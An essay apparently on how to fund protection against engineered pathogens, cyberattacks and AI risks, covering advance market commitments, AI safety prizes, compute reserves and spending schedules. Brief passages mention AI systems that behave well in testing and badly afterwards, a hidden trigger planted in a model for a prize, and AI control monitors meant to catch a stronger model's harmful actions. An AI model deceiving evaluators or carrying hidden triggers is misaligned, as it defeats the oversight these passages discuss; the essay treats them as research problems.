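Operation Warp Speed was a targeted purchase. Officials knew which virus they were fighting and roughly how much damage it was doing each month, and they diversified only across remedies. Its record is good evidence about how to buy protection against a known threat, but much weaker evidence about how to divide money among engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems when nobody knows which will do the most harm.

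Vaccine buyers also had a reliable test. Large trials showed within a year that two vaccines were about 95 percent effective, so governments knew which factories to run. A funder who backs ten alignment techniques may never get such a clear result, because an AI system could behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

One successful vaccine could protect people everywhere, but AI safety depends on every developer, because a single careless one could cause a disaster that affects everyone. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their systems under control, the chance that all five succeed is 59 percent. Funding more safety techniques won't help with a developer who uses none of them, so some of the money may do more good helping the least careful developers adopt an existing safeguard.

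Attackers, unlike viruses, can also deliberately change their plans in response to a defence. Suppose people who can no longer order dangerous DNA turn to other methods, which cause a third as much harm as the targeted measure prevents. The measure then removes a net 60 percent of the named threat's harm instead of 90 percent, and it beats the broad purchase only if that threat accounts for more than 83 percent of the total harm.

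## Paying for protection that does not exist yet

A planner may decide what kind of protection to buy and then find that nobody makes it yet. For example, no method reliably stops a capable AI system from deceiving the people who supervise it. Somebody has to do the research first. That research may well fail, and the type of contract determines who loses money if it does.

Funders distinguish *push funding*, which pays for work whether or not it succeeds, from *pull funding*, which pays only for results. In a 2026 post for the Center for Global Development (CGD), the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs pull funding, argued that it works well when funders know what they need but not who can best provide it. Five common contracts divide the risk differently.

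| Contract | Who loses if the research fails | What the buyer must specify in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The buyer | A research question and a recipient |
| Milestone payments | The buyer for stages that succeeded, the developer for the stage that failed | The stages, and a test for each one |
| Prize | The developer | The result, and how judges will recognise it |
| Advance purchase agreement | Depends on how much the buyer pays before delivery | The supplier, product, quantity and price |
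| Advance market commitment | The developer, who may also lose if the product works but few customers order it | A standard open to any supplier, the price and the total quantity |

A buyer can offer a grant knowing very little about the eventual product, but has to be good at choosing people. Milestone payments require the buyer to know roughly what route the research will take. A prize leaves the route open, but it pays for one working example and doesn't ensure that anyone will manufacture it. The last two contracts pay for quantities. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government signed an advance purchase agreement to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million vaccine doses if the vaccine worked.

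### How large the payment must be

Suppose a developer would have to spend $200 million on research and has a 25 percent chance of success. A buyer who pays only for success must offer enough to cover that cost on average:

payment × 0.25 = $200 million

The payment must therefore reach $800 million. This is four times the size of a grant, but the buyer pays it only a quarter of the time, so the average cost is the same.

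Now suppose three identical developers, whose chances of success are independent, share one payment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. Together they spend $600 million, so the payment must be at least $600 million ÷ 0.58, or about $1.04 billion. The buyer's average cost rises from $200 million to $600 million. Paying for the two extra developers is worthwhile if the product is worth more than about $1.2 billion, which is the extra $400 million divided by the 33-percentage-point increase in the chance of success.

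Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) similarly warn in *Advance Market Commitments* that rewarding several suppliers of a technology that is still far off weakens the incentive to be first and may raise total costs substantially. The calculation also assumes that the developers would fail for different reasons. If all three would succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 25 percent and the payment needed to attract all three rises to $2.4 billion.

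A donor with $1.04 billion could instead make five grants of $200 million. If each recipient has a 25 percent chance, at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the shared payment. Grants are therefore attractive to a donor who expects leftover money to be useless after some deadline. But if half the applicants know they have no chance, and the donor cannot tell which ones they are, the five grants succeed only about 49 percent of the time. Those applicants would accept a grant, but they would not spend $200 million of their own competing for a payment they could not win.

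Developers will want a larger payment if they doubt that the buyer will pay. If they think a successful product has only an 80 percent chance of earning the payment, the payment must rise from $800 million to $1 billion. In one version of this problem, which economists call the *hold-up problem*, the buyer can push the price down once a developer has spent the money, and a developer who expects this may never start. A legally binding promise made before the research begins helps solve this.

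Many developers also can't raise $200 million. The buyer can pay half the research cost in advance, which halves the payment needed on success to $400 million. Paying at milestones can help even more if early work reveals which projects are hopeless. Suppose the first stage costs $50 million, the second costs $150 million, and each has an even chance of success. A developer who stops if the first stage fails would spend $125 million on average. Payments of $100 million for success in the first stage and $300 million for success in the second would cover that average cost, and the developer could lose at most $100 million.

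### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors first tried an advance market commitment on vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and did not cover all the strains common there. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009.

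Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised to supply a share of them could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which entitled each to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund added $3.50 to the price of roughly the first fifth of each firm's doses, so they received $7 for each of those and $3.50 for each of the rest.

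Tying the money to promised capacity was important. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors only add a subsidy to each dose, a firm with no competitors can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, though more slowly.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and suppliers were distributing more than 160 million doses a year. Gavi reports that coverage in the countries it supports reached 49 percent in 2019, just above the world average of 48 percent. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives, but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

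The claim that the Advance Market Commitment (AMC) sped up research is weak. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that other manufacturers had begun developing vaccines before the scheme existed. By mid-2020, 82 percent of the money had gone to Pfizer and GSK. Gavi's own final evaluation also found no evidence that the scheme accelerated new products, though it did encourage multi-dose vials, which lowered costs. The Serum Institute of India qualified with a new vaccine in 2019, ten years after the launch, and it had also received substantial push funding.

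The evidence that the scheme increased supply is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen only as fast as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine. But this is a comparison with only one other product, and Gavi's 2015 *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* concluded that the commitment could not be given all the credit, partly because the World Health Organization had already strongly recommended the vaccine.

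MSF reports that, even with the subsidy, shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. It blames early forecasts that were too low, since manufacturers built only enough capacity to fill their contracts. The final evaluation found that, over the whole scheme, Gavi's forecasts tended to be too high and manufacturers came to trust them less. A buyer who promises to pay for a quantity has to forecast demand, and forecasts that are too low or too high can both do harm.

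MSF also thinks the donors paid too much because they knew too little about manufacturing costs. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, reply that offering too little is the worse mistake. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 is better than $2 if there is even a 4 percent risk that the firms would refuse to take part at the lower price. But they concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, because both later continued to supply at $2.90.

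The dispute about research matters most for AI. The vaccines were already in late-stage trials, so the scheme mainly tested whether a promise of payment could get factories built. It provides little evidence about whether such a promise can produce an invention that nobody yet knows how to make. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) later used a formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* and found that the best design for a commitment differs markedly depending on how far the product has been developed.

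### Buying carbon removal before the technology was ready

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers led by the payments company Stripe, set out to buy a much less mature product. In 2022 it promised to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030, paying companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. At the time, about a dozen companies were trying to do this, and no independent registry checked how much carbon they removed. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that there are now hundreds of companies, and that registries have verified deliveries for all the major methods.

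Frontier offers early-stage teams research grants or *prepurchases*, worth about $250,000 to $1.5 million, with some or all of the money paid in advance. It offers more mature suppliers *offtakes*, worth about $10 million to $50 million, under which buyers pay an agreed price only for the carbon a supplier removes. According to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*, offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million in new contracts in 2025.

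In October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* page showed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons. Suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tons, or 5 percent, and Frontier warns that some of the rest may never arrive. Most of the money is in offtakes, so suppliers and their investors will bear most of the cost of any failed deliveries.

Frontier calls itself an advance market commitment, but its offtakes are closer to advance purchase agreements. Frontier evaluates companies individually, chooses some and agrees a price with each, instead of offering one price to anyone who meets a standard. This makes sense for an immature technology, because in 2022 nobody could have named one price that suited more than 20 different methods. But Frontier then has to pick winners, which an advance market commitment is supposed to avoid.

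In June 2026 the buyers, who now include Anthropic, committed another $915 million. Frontier plans to spend it on about 10 to 15 larger purchases, with contracts of eight to ten years, because four years of buying have shown it which methods look most promising. Its early purchases therefore worked partly as pilots. But the growth figures come from Frontier itself, and they don't show how much of the growth it caused, because several governments and more than 350 other companies also began supporting carbon removal in those years.

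### Results that AI funders could buy

Funders of AI safety still mostly choose projects in advance. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offered grants of up to £1 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals on a list of research topics.

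No government or donor appears to have adopted an advance market commitment for AI safety by late 2026. The UK has made a £150 million advance commitment, but it is to buy novel AI chips. Another British scheme, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, buys research and development from AI start-ups and includes cyber security among its aims. The Market Shaping Accelerator has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of pull funding for products ranging from water sensors to antiviral drugs, but none for AI safety.

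Advance market commitments are rare in every field. CGD attributes this to their high cost, the time needed to design them and the shortage of institutions able to run them. Its post proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would standardise contracts, arrange independent checks and make payments.

The most concrete proposals for AI involve hardware. *AI safety prizes* (Delaney, July 2026) suggested an advance market commitment for devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify such a device in detail, and a buyer could test it by trying to train a model with it installed. But the buyer would need data centre owners who were willing or legally obliged to install it. Without them, a prize for a working prototype would be cheaper than a promise to buy thousands of devices.

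Delaney thinks prizes could also work for AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Contestants would have to build a monitor from a weak model and catch a minimum share of a stronger model's harmful actions, within a fixed computing budget. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a small precedent. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find a hidden trigger they had planted in a model. Judging was easy because the organisers already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows the answer in advance when a model has acquired a dangerous tendency by accident.

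*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay about how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its funds, proposes committing billions of dollars to pay for protections that do not exist yet. One example is a cheap security measure that lowers, by a stated percentage, the risk of someone stealing a model's weights. Investors could then finance promising teams in return for a share of the payment, much as they finance start-ups.

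### The difficulty of defining a safety result

Paying developers for a test result gives them a reason to pass the test in the easiest way. This is a form of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have an incentive to improve it. AI safety is especially vulnerable because many of its tests partly measure general capability. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. A company could therefore win a safety payment by training a more capable model, which it would have done anyway and which might increase the danger.

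Suppose the test for the $800 million payment passes every product that works and one in five that don't. A developer who spends $200 million on real research has a 40 percent chance of passing, including the chance that its product passes without working, and an expected profit of $120 million. A rival who spends $20 million on a product designed only to look right would have a 20 percent chance of passing, but a higher expected profit of $140 million.

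Adding a second test whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would change this. If it also passes one bad product in five, only 4 percent of bad products pass both. Real research then has an expected profit of $24 million and imitation only $12 million. With these costs, research is more profitable than imitation whenever fewer than 10 percent of bad products pass. Buyers should therefore pay to measure how often their test passes useless products, for instance by hiring people to cheat before any real contestant enters.

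Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to AI alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, and suggests that a diverse panel of experts could decide instead. Experts can notice a trick that a fixed test would miss, but contestants may try to please the judges or doubt their fairness. The essay on the OpenAI Foundation describes an XPRIZE competition in which the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the published criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody won the grand prize. After a dispute like that, developers would want a larger payment to offset the risk of not receiving it.

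The essay itself suggests having independent superforecasters estimate how much a security measure lowers the risk of theft. This would make it possible to pay for a reduction in risk that no single test can measure. However, the estimates would be hard to check, because most of the thefts the forecasters were asked about would never happen, with or without the measure.

Judges could also award prizes years after the work is done. A commenter on Delaney's post proposes a $1 billion fund that rewards whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years. A new jury would judge each year's work annually for the next ten years, awarding $10 million each time. Later juries would know which safeguards had failed. The delay is expensive because investors who want a return of 10 percent a year would need about 2.6 times as much money after a ten-year wait. Delaney argues that a funder gains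 by keeping the prize money invested in the meantime. Another commenter replies that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do.

Smaller payments for partial results would shorten the wait and limit how much a funder loses to any one flawed test. Delaney would make them conditional on sharing the findings so that other teams don't repeat the work. A reader of the essay on the OpenAI Foundation raises a different doubt, that AI systems may soon be able to do the research themselves where a good automatic measure of safety already exists. A large prize could then pay people for progress that was about to become cheap.

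The essay recommends spending a few million dollars on choosing and defining the targets before offering billions. This seems right, but the process takes time. Kremer and Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004, donors pledged money for pneumococcal vaccines in 2007, and the first contracts were signed in 2010, for vaccines that were already nearly finished. A planner who needs a new way to test AI models within two years should probably rely on grants and milestone payments, and use pull funding for parts with a clear specification, such as a tamper-proof device.

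## Holding compute in reserve

A planner can already buy computing power, but the difficulty is having enough when an emergency starts. In 2026, US intelligence agencies did not have the chips they needed to make full use of the newest AI models. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy more, according to current and former officials in a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran in May. The new models used more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier, and officials worried that the agencies were falling behind in testing and using them.

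The request was more than a tenth of what Congress gave the National Intelligence Program for 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* puts at $78.1 billion. The Pentagon asked for even more. Its "AI Arsenal" plan for the 2027 budget year would spend $29.5 billion on secure data centres and the chips to fill them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The government would own both the centres and the chips, and the new centres would replace scattered clusters of chips.

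Officials wanted most of these machines for everyday work, such as espionage and military planning. Machines in everyday use can still serve as a reserve, but only if someone has the authority to reassign them quickly.

### What Congress has done

By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the package meant to pay for AI Arsenal. The Pentagon had asked for the money outside its regular budget, in a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Senior Republicans disliked this approach. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated".

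On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill, which moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the items the bill would fund, but not AI computing. The bill might still pay for some chips under another heading, but it was only a committee proposal. The government was running on temporary funding until 11 December, and the fate of the reconciliation package was unsettled, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

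It is unclear whether the spy agencies will get their $9 billion, because most of the intelligence budget is secret and Congress has not publicly confirmed the funding. The House intelligence committee has approved a bill with more investment in AI, but such a bill only authorises spending, and a separate bill has to provide the money.

The senators' reasons for preferring the regular budget apply to any reserve of chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the previous reconciliation package to specific purchases almost a year after Congress passed it. Programmes that depend on such packages also get nothing extra when Congress misses its deadline and temporarily extends the regular budget. A single payment can build a data centre, but electricity,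 staff and new chips cost money every year. If half of the $29.5 billion went on hardware that lasts five years, replacing it would cost about $3 billion a year.

Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that most US military commands buy AI software from the same operating accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. The White House's June request to Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money included no dedicated funding for AI software. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells such software to the military and would gain from the extra spending he recommends, as he acknowledges. But his point about the accounts matters to anyone planning a compute reserve, because machines are of little use without software or staff.

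### OpenAI's comparison with oil

Four days after the New York Times published its story, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress and asked them to secure "strategic compute". He meant a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He argued that the government should obtain this capacity in advance, because models improve within months and new computing capacity takes much longer to install. He named no sum, but wanted more than a one-time payment.

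OpenAI sells its models to the government and can sell more of them to a government with more chips. That is a reason to check how much capacity the government needs, and for which tasks, before accepting that it needs a great deal, though it doesn't make the argument about lead times wrong. The letter also contains little about how the government would use competing models or free ones.

Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency stock of crude oil that the United States created in 1975 after an oil embargo. He acknowledged that there were differences but didn't list them. The most important is that crude oil can still be made into good petrol after thirty years in a salt cavern, whereas chips lose value with each new generation. A government can also make a profit by buying oil when prices are low and selling it in a crisis, but it will rarely make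 money this way on chips.

If a government fills the reserve during a shortage, every chip it leaves in a warehouse is one that a hospital, a university or a safety researcher cannot use. Buying oil for a reserve also takes supply from other buyers, but oil producers can usually pump more within months, while chip factories take years to build.

Chips also need more support than oil. Private companies already run the refineries that take oil from the reserve, but a reserve of chips needs a building with enough power and cooling, and people who know how to operate it. The Pentagon plans to build its data centres and buy the chips at the same time, so the chips could arrive before the buildings are ready. If $15 billion of chips arrived six months early, they would lose about $1.5 billion of their value in that time, assuming a loss of 20 percent a year.

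Reserved chips don't help people who lack a model to run on them or permission to run it. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model from the National Security Agency, whose analysts had been using it to find weaknesses in classified networks, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, an opinion article in The Bulwark.

Lehane's best example is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already there, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it securely for national security research. But even this took time. The laboratory announced the work on 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5.

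The comparison with oil works best if supplies from abroad stop. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a blockade cut them off, nobody could buy newer chips, and an old stockpile would become much more valuable. A planner who mainly fears a blockade therefore has a better reason to store chips than one who fears a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would probably require the newest hardware.

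### Four ways to hold compute

A government can keep machines idle for an emergency, or use them for ordinary work until one happens. It can also reserve capacity from a cloud company, or use the law to get capacity before private customers do. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Form of reserve | Cost in a calm year | Time to start | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | Very high | Hours | The chips are out of date, or nobody has practised using them |
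| Machines in ordinary use | Low | Days | The usual users resist, or important work stops |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Medium, or high if it stands empty | Hours to days | The supplier keeps the chips for itself |
| Legal priority | Almost nothing | Weeks | The company disputes the order, or has no suitable machines |

Keeping machines idle makes sense only for small, urgent jobs, such as checking within hours whether a model that criminals have just stolen could be used to attack power stations. A few hundred chips might be enough, and leaving them idle would cost relatively little.

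Cloud companies already keep larger amounts of capacity available cheaply by renting machines at a discount to customers who agree to lose them at a few minutes' notice. A government could pay for the right to displace those customers, and the discount would be a rough measure of how much they mind the interruption. Agencies with secret data have fewer choices because they can use only machines in buildings that meet special security rules.

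Legal priority has the lowest yearly cost. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. It used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to help vaccine makers obtain supplies and factory time, but this left some other patients short of medicine. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a serious eye disease, because vaccine orders had taken the factory time it needed.

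Legal priority is less useful when the scarce resource doesn't exist yet. An official can put the government first in the queue for chips, but the data centre still needs electricity. A US order also can't bind a factory in Taiwan. Legal priority therefore works better as an addition to other reserves than as a substitute for them, and it is especially useful for making a reluctant cloud company release machines it already owns.

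### How a takeover worked during the pandemic

The United States has tried redirecting computers already in ordinary use. In March 2020, government agencies, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give virus researchers free time on their supercomputers. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for a permanent version of the consortium, describes this effort.

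The consortium had a working system within a week, mainly because it used the National Science Foundation's existing software and procedures for judging research proposals. Scientists applied through a single website, reviewers assessed each proposal, and staff matched the successful ones to suitable machines. By the time of the 2021 plan, the consortium had 43 members and had reviewed more than 180 proposals, over 100 of which had led to projects. These included work on the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies.

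The consortium started faster without formal agreements, but their absence limited what it could do. Nobody had settled who would own the results, so it could support only research that scientists would publish openly, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. The council also concluded that earlier contact with health agencies could have increased the consortium's effect on patient care.

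The owners diverted machines and staff from their usual users, which delayed unrelated projects and gave the people running the consortium a great deal of extra work. The council does not say how many projects were delayed or for how long. It also does not estimate how much sooner any treatment arrived, so the consortium is good evidence that people can redirect computers quickly but weak evidence of how much that helped. The council was also judging a programme that the government had helped to run.

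The council proposed that the government pay for extra capacity on machines that agencies were buying anyway, to reduce the disruption next time. The agencies could use all of it in calm periods but would have to give up a much larger share in an emergency. The council estimated from similar arrangements that about 20 percent more capacity would be enough. It also wanted a permanent office and shared software, at $2 million a year each, and at least one practice exercise a year.

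The council compared its plan to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of airlines that promise to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis in return for government business. The military has activated the fleet three times, most recently in August 2021 to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. The fleet is a helpful precedent because the arrangement has held up in real crises. But an AI emergency might suddenly make chips many times more profitable for their owners, which an evacuation doesn't do for aircraft.

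The council asked the public for ideas before it published the plan and received seven responses. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, said that owners should not be able to opt out once their machines match a need. It also warned that a crisis could disable some of the reserve. This is a particular concern with AI, since a cyberattack might hit the data centres that defenders are relying on.

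### The yearly cost of a $1 billion cluster

Most of the cost of keeping chips comes from their loss of value. In 2025 Amazon began to spread the cost of some of its servers over five years instead of six, because AI technology was changing faster. On that schedule, hardware that cost $1 billion loses $200 million of its value every year. Interest at 4 percent adds $40 million in the first year. If space, repairs and operators cost another 5 percent of the purchase price, the total is

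$200 million + $40 million + $50 million = $290 million

or 29 percent of the purchase price. The lifetime matters more than anything else. If the hardware lasted only three years, the total would be about $423 million, and if it lasted six it would be about $257 million. Accounting schedules are also only a rough guide to what a chip is worth in an emergency. A shortage can slow the fall in prices, since buyers who can't get new chips pay more for old ones, while a much better chip can speed it up.

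The cost per use can be far higher than the yearly cost suggests. If the government has a 5 percent chance of needing the cluster each year, it will spend an average of $5.8 billion on carrying costs for each emergency. At 20 percent, the average is about $1.5 billion.

Switching the machines off saves very little money. A cluster of this price might draw about 25 megawatts, which would cost around $20 million a year at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who switches it off still pays more than 90 percent of the cost of running it. The owner should therefore use the machines for other work, unless the reserved job is so urgent that even a short handover would be too slow.

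The same figures can be used to test the council's 20 percent proposal, with the yearly cost rounded to 30 percent of the hardware's value. Suppose an agency has a $1 billion cluster and the reserve office pays for another $200 million of hardware. In return, the agency promises to hand over 60 percent of the enlarged cluster, worth $720 million, in an emergency. The extra hardware costs $60 million a year to keep, whereas an idle reserve of $720 million would cost $216 million.

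The saving has a price during an emergency, when the agency has only $480 million of hardware left for its own work, $520 million less than it had before the arrangement. If the interrupted work is worth exactly what those missing machines cost to keep, a full year of interruption costs $156 million. The shared cluster is therefore cheaper than an idle one as long as

share of time spent in emergencies × (value of interrupted work ÷ cost of the machines it uses) < 1

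If emergencies take up one year in ten, an idle reserve is the better buy only if the agency's work is worth at least ten times what the machines cost. Some work could be worth that much. For example, if a weather service lost its computers during hurricane season, the resulting harm might be greater than the harm the extra capacity prevented. But the owner of a shared reserve can keep such work running and interrupt less important jobs instead, if someone has ranked the jobs beforehand.

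### A supplier that may not deliver

A planner who reserves cloud capacity avoids most of these costs but has to trust the supplier to provide it. In the capacity example, if the supplier refuses, the planner has to buy late, which cuts the gain in a severe case from 88 to 15, before subtracting the 2 for the option.

If the risk has a 20 percent chance of being severe, the option's expected gain is 15.6 − 14.6r, where r is the chance that the compute is not delivered. In the earlier test, the option needed at least a 62 percent chance of delivery to be the better choice, so buying outright is better when r is above about 38 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the chance that the risk is severe.

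| Chance that the risk is severe | Highest tolerable chance of non-delivery | Best choice above that |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | Wait |
| 10% | 73% | Wait |
| 20% | 38% | Buy outright |
| 30% | 20% | Buy outright |
| 50% | 5% | Buy outright |

A planner who puts the chance of severe harm at 50 percent should therefore accept an option only from a supplier who is almost certain to honour it. A planner who puts it at 10 percent can accept one from a quite unreliable supplier, because buying the compute outright gains nothing on average and buying it late is a poor alternative.

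The cost of holding chips, however, favors options. Suppose a planner who buys outright has to keep the capacity ready for two years before learning whether the risk is severe, and spends 3 a year on new chips, interest and upkeep. The gain from buying outright then falls from 10 to 4. If the option's fee of 2 covers the same two years, the option is better as long as the chance of non-delivery is below 79 percent. The case for owning compute rather than holding an option is therefore weaker the longer it may be before the compute is needed.

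### Why suppliers become less reliable when it matters

Many people who work on AI safety expect a period they call *crunch time*, when AI systems do much of the research that produces the next systems and people make the most consequential safety decisions. Chips would then be far more valuable to their owners, because each one could run AI researchers around the clock. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and develop their own AI models, so they would have a strong reason to keep their chips for themselves. A cloud company with no models of its own would have less use for its chips, but an AI developer could offer it far more than the government's agreed price.

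A supplier who cares only about money will deliver if

agreed price + penalty for refusing > value of the chips in another use

In the capacity example, the agreed price is 12. With a penalty of 5 for breaking the contract, the supplier delivers as long as the chips are worth less than 17 elsewhere. The contract looks safe if the chips would normally earn 10. But if crunch time raises their value to 40, the supplier gains 23 by breaking the contract, and only a penalty above 28 would prevent that.

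Returning the option fee would hardly help the buyer. If the supplier repays the fee of 2 whenever it fails to deliver, the chance of non-delivery that the buyer can tolerate at a 20 percent risk rises only from 38 to 39 percent. Full compensation would be 73, about five times everything the supplier would earn from the contract, and few suppliers would agree to that. Money also can't undo some of the harm that the missing protection would have prevented. A court order to deliver would be more useful than damages, but only if it came within days.

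A supplier's past reliability can mislead a planner. Suppose a supplier fails 10 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and 60 percent of the time in crunch time. Yearly drills would show a failure rate of about 10 percent, which implies an expected gain of 14.1 from the option. But the planner would use the option only in crunch time, when the supplier is least reliable, so the real gain would be 6.8, less than the 10 from buying outright. Drills can still find broken software and missing passwords, but they can't show what a company will do when refusing has become very profitable.

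Reserving compute with several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, since crunch time would tempt them all to break their commitments at once. Several buyers may also be relying on the same machines. If three agencies each reserve the same spare cluster, assuming the others won't need it that week, a national emergency will leave at least two of them without it. A public register of reserved capacity would reveal the overlap. Donors who plan to buy AI labour during crunch time and safety teams that depend on their employer's pledge of computing power would face the same competition for chips.

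Physical control of the hardware is a government's best protection against a supplier refusing access. A supplier can more easily delay access to its own data centre than remove machines from a government building. A government could rent hardware, keep it on its own premises, run it with its own staff, and let the supplier sell the unused time to customers who accept interruption. This would cost more than an ordinary cloud contract, but to withhold the compute the supplier would have to do something much more conspicuous than reject a request.

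Some jobs are so sensitive that the government should own the computers that run them. If officials suspect that a company's newest model is dangerous, they need to test it on computers that the company doesn't control. They also need to avoid relying on a cloud provider that rents computers to the company, because that provider could lose a major customer. A modest government cluster would avoid this conflict of interest, and it could run ordinary research until officials need it. Larger jobs that can tolerate some delay could still use cloud contracts and legal priority.

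## Dividing money between spending now and holding it

A donor with a fund for AI safety has to decide each year how much to spend and how much to keep invested. Invested money can grow, unlike stored chips, and a donor who waits may learn which dangers are real. But AI may become dangerous before the money is spent, and some work takes years at any budget. A new research group, for example, has to hire people, find out what it is good at and earn the trust of officials.

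Diminishing returns are a reason to do some of each. Suppose a donor can spend only now or in five years, and four times the money achieves twice as much at either date. If the invested money grows by a factor g, and has a chance s of still being useful in five years, the best share to spend now is

1 ÷ (1 + g × s²)

If the money doubles while held and will certainly still be useful, the donor should spend a third of it now. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI arrives first and makes the held money useless, the share to spend now rises to about half. Without diminishing returns, the donor would hold everything even with that risk, because each unit held would become 1.4 units on average.

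### Early and late scenarios

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was one of the first formal treatments of this question. It compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in the five decades after that. Almost everyone thought the later period much more likely. But if AI came early, people would have had less time to work on the problem, so each extra unit of work would matter more.

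In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the value of work on early AI, divided by the value of work on late AI, is

ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on late AI ÷ total work on early AI)

The median guesses from researchers at the institute were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for how relevant today's work would be, and 10 for the total work. Multiplying these medians gives an estimate that work on early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable, but the lowest guesses give 0.12 and the highest give 153.

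A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so both fields keep growing exponentially. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and work on late AI becomes about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and drew only the weak conclusion that early AI probably deserved more attention. Both models compare uses of today's effort, so neither provides a spending schedule. But they do show that some spending can't wait, because only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon.

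### Dickens's model

Dickens calculated a spending schedule in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, all safety donors act as one. Once a decade they decide how much of their money to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can use whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies. The six inputs are the starting capital, the rate of return, and a median and a spread for both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed.

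If the median date for AGI is 2050, the donors should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then up to about 3 percent of their capital a year as the date gets closer. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1 percent a year after that.

These rates are low partly because money left over after AGI has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions spent everything. The donors can also turn any sum into research instantly, so starting late sets them back less than it would in reality. Dickens calls it a toy model and claims only that it supports the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI is closer.

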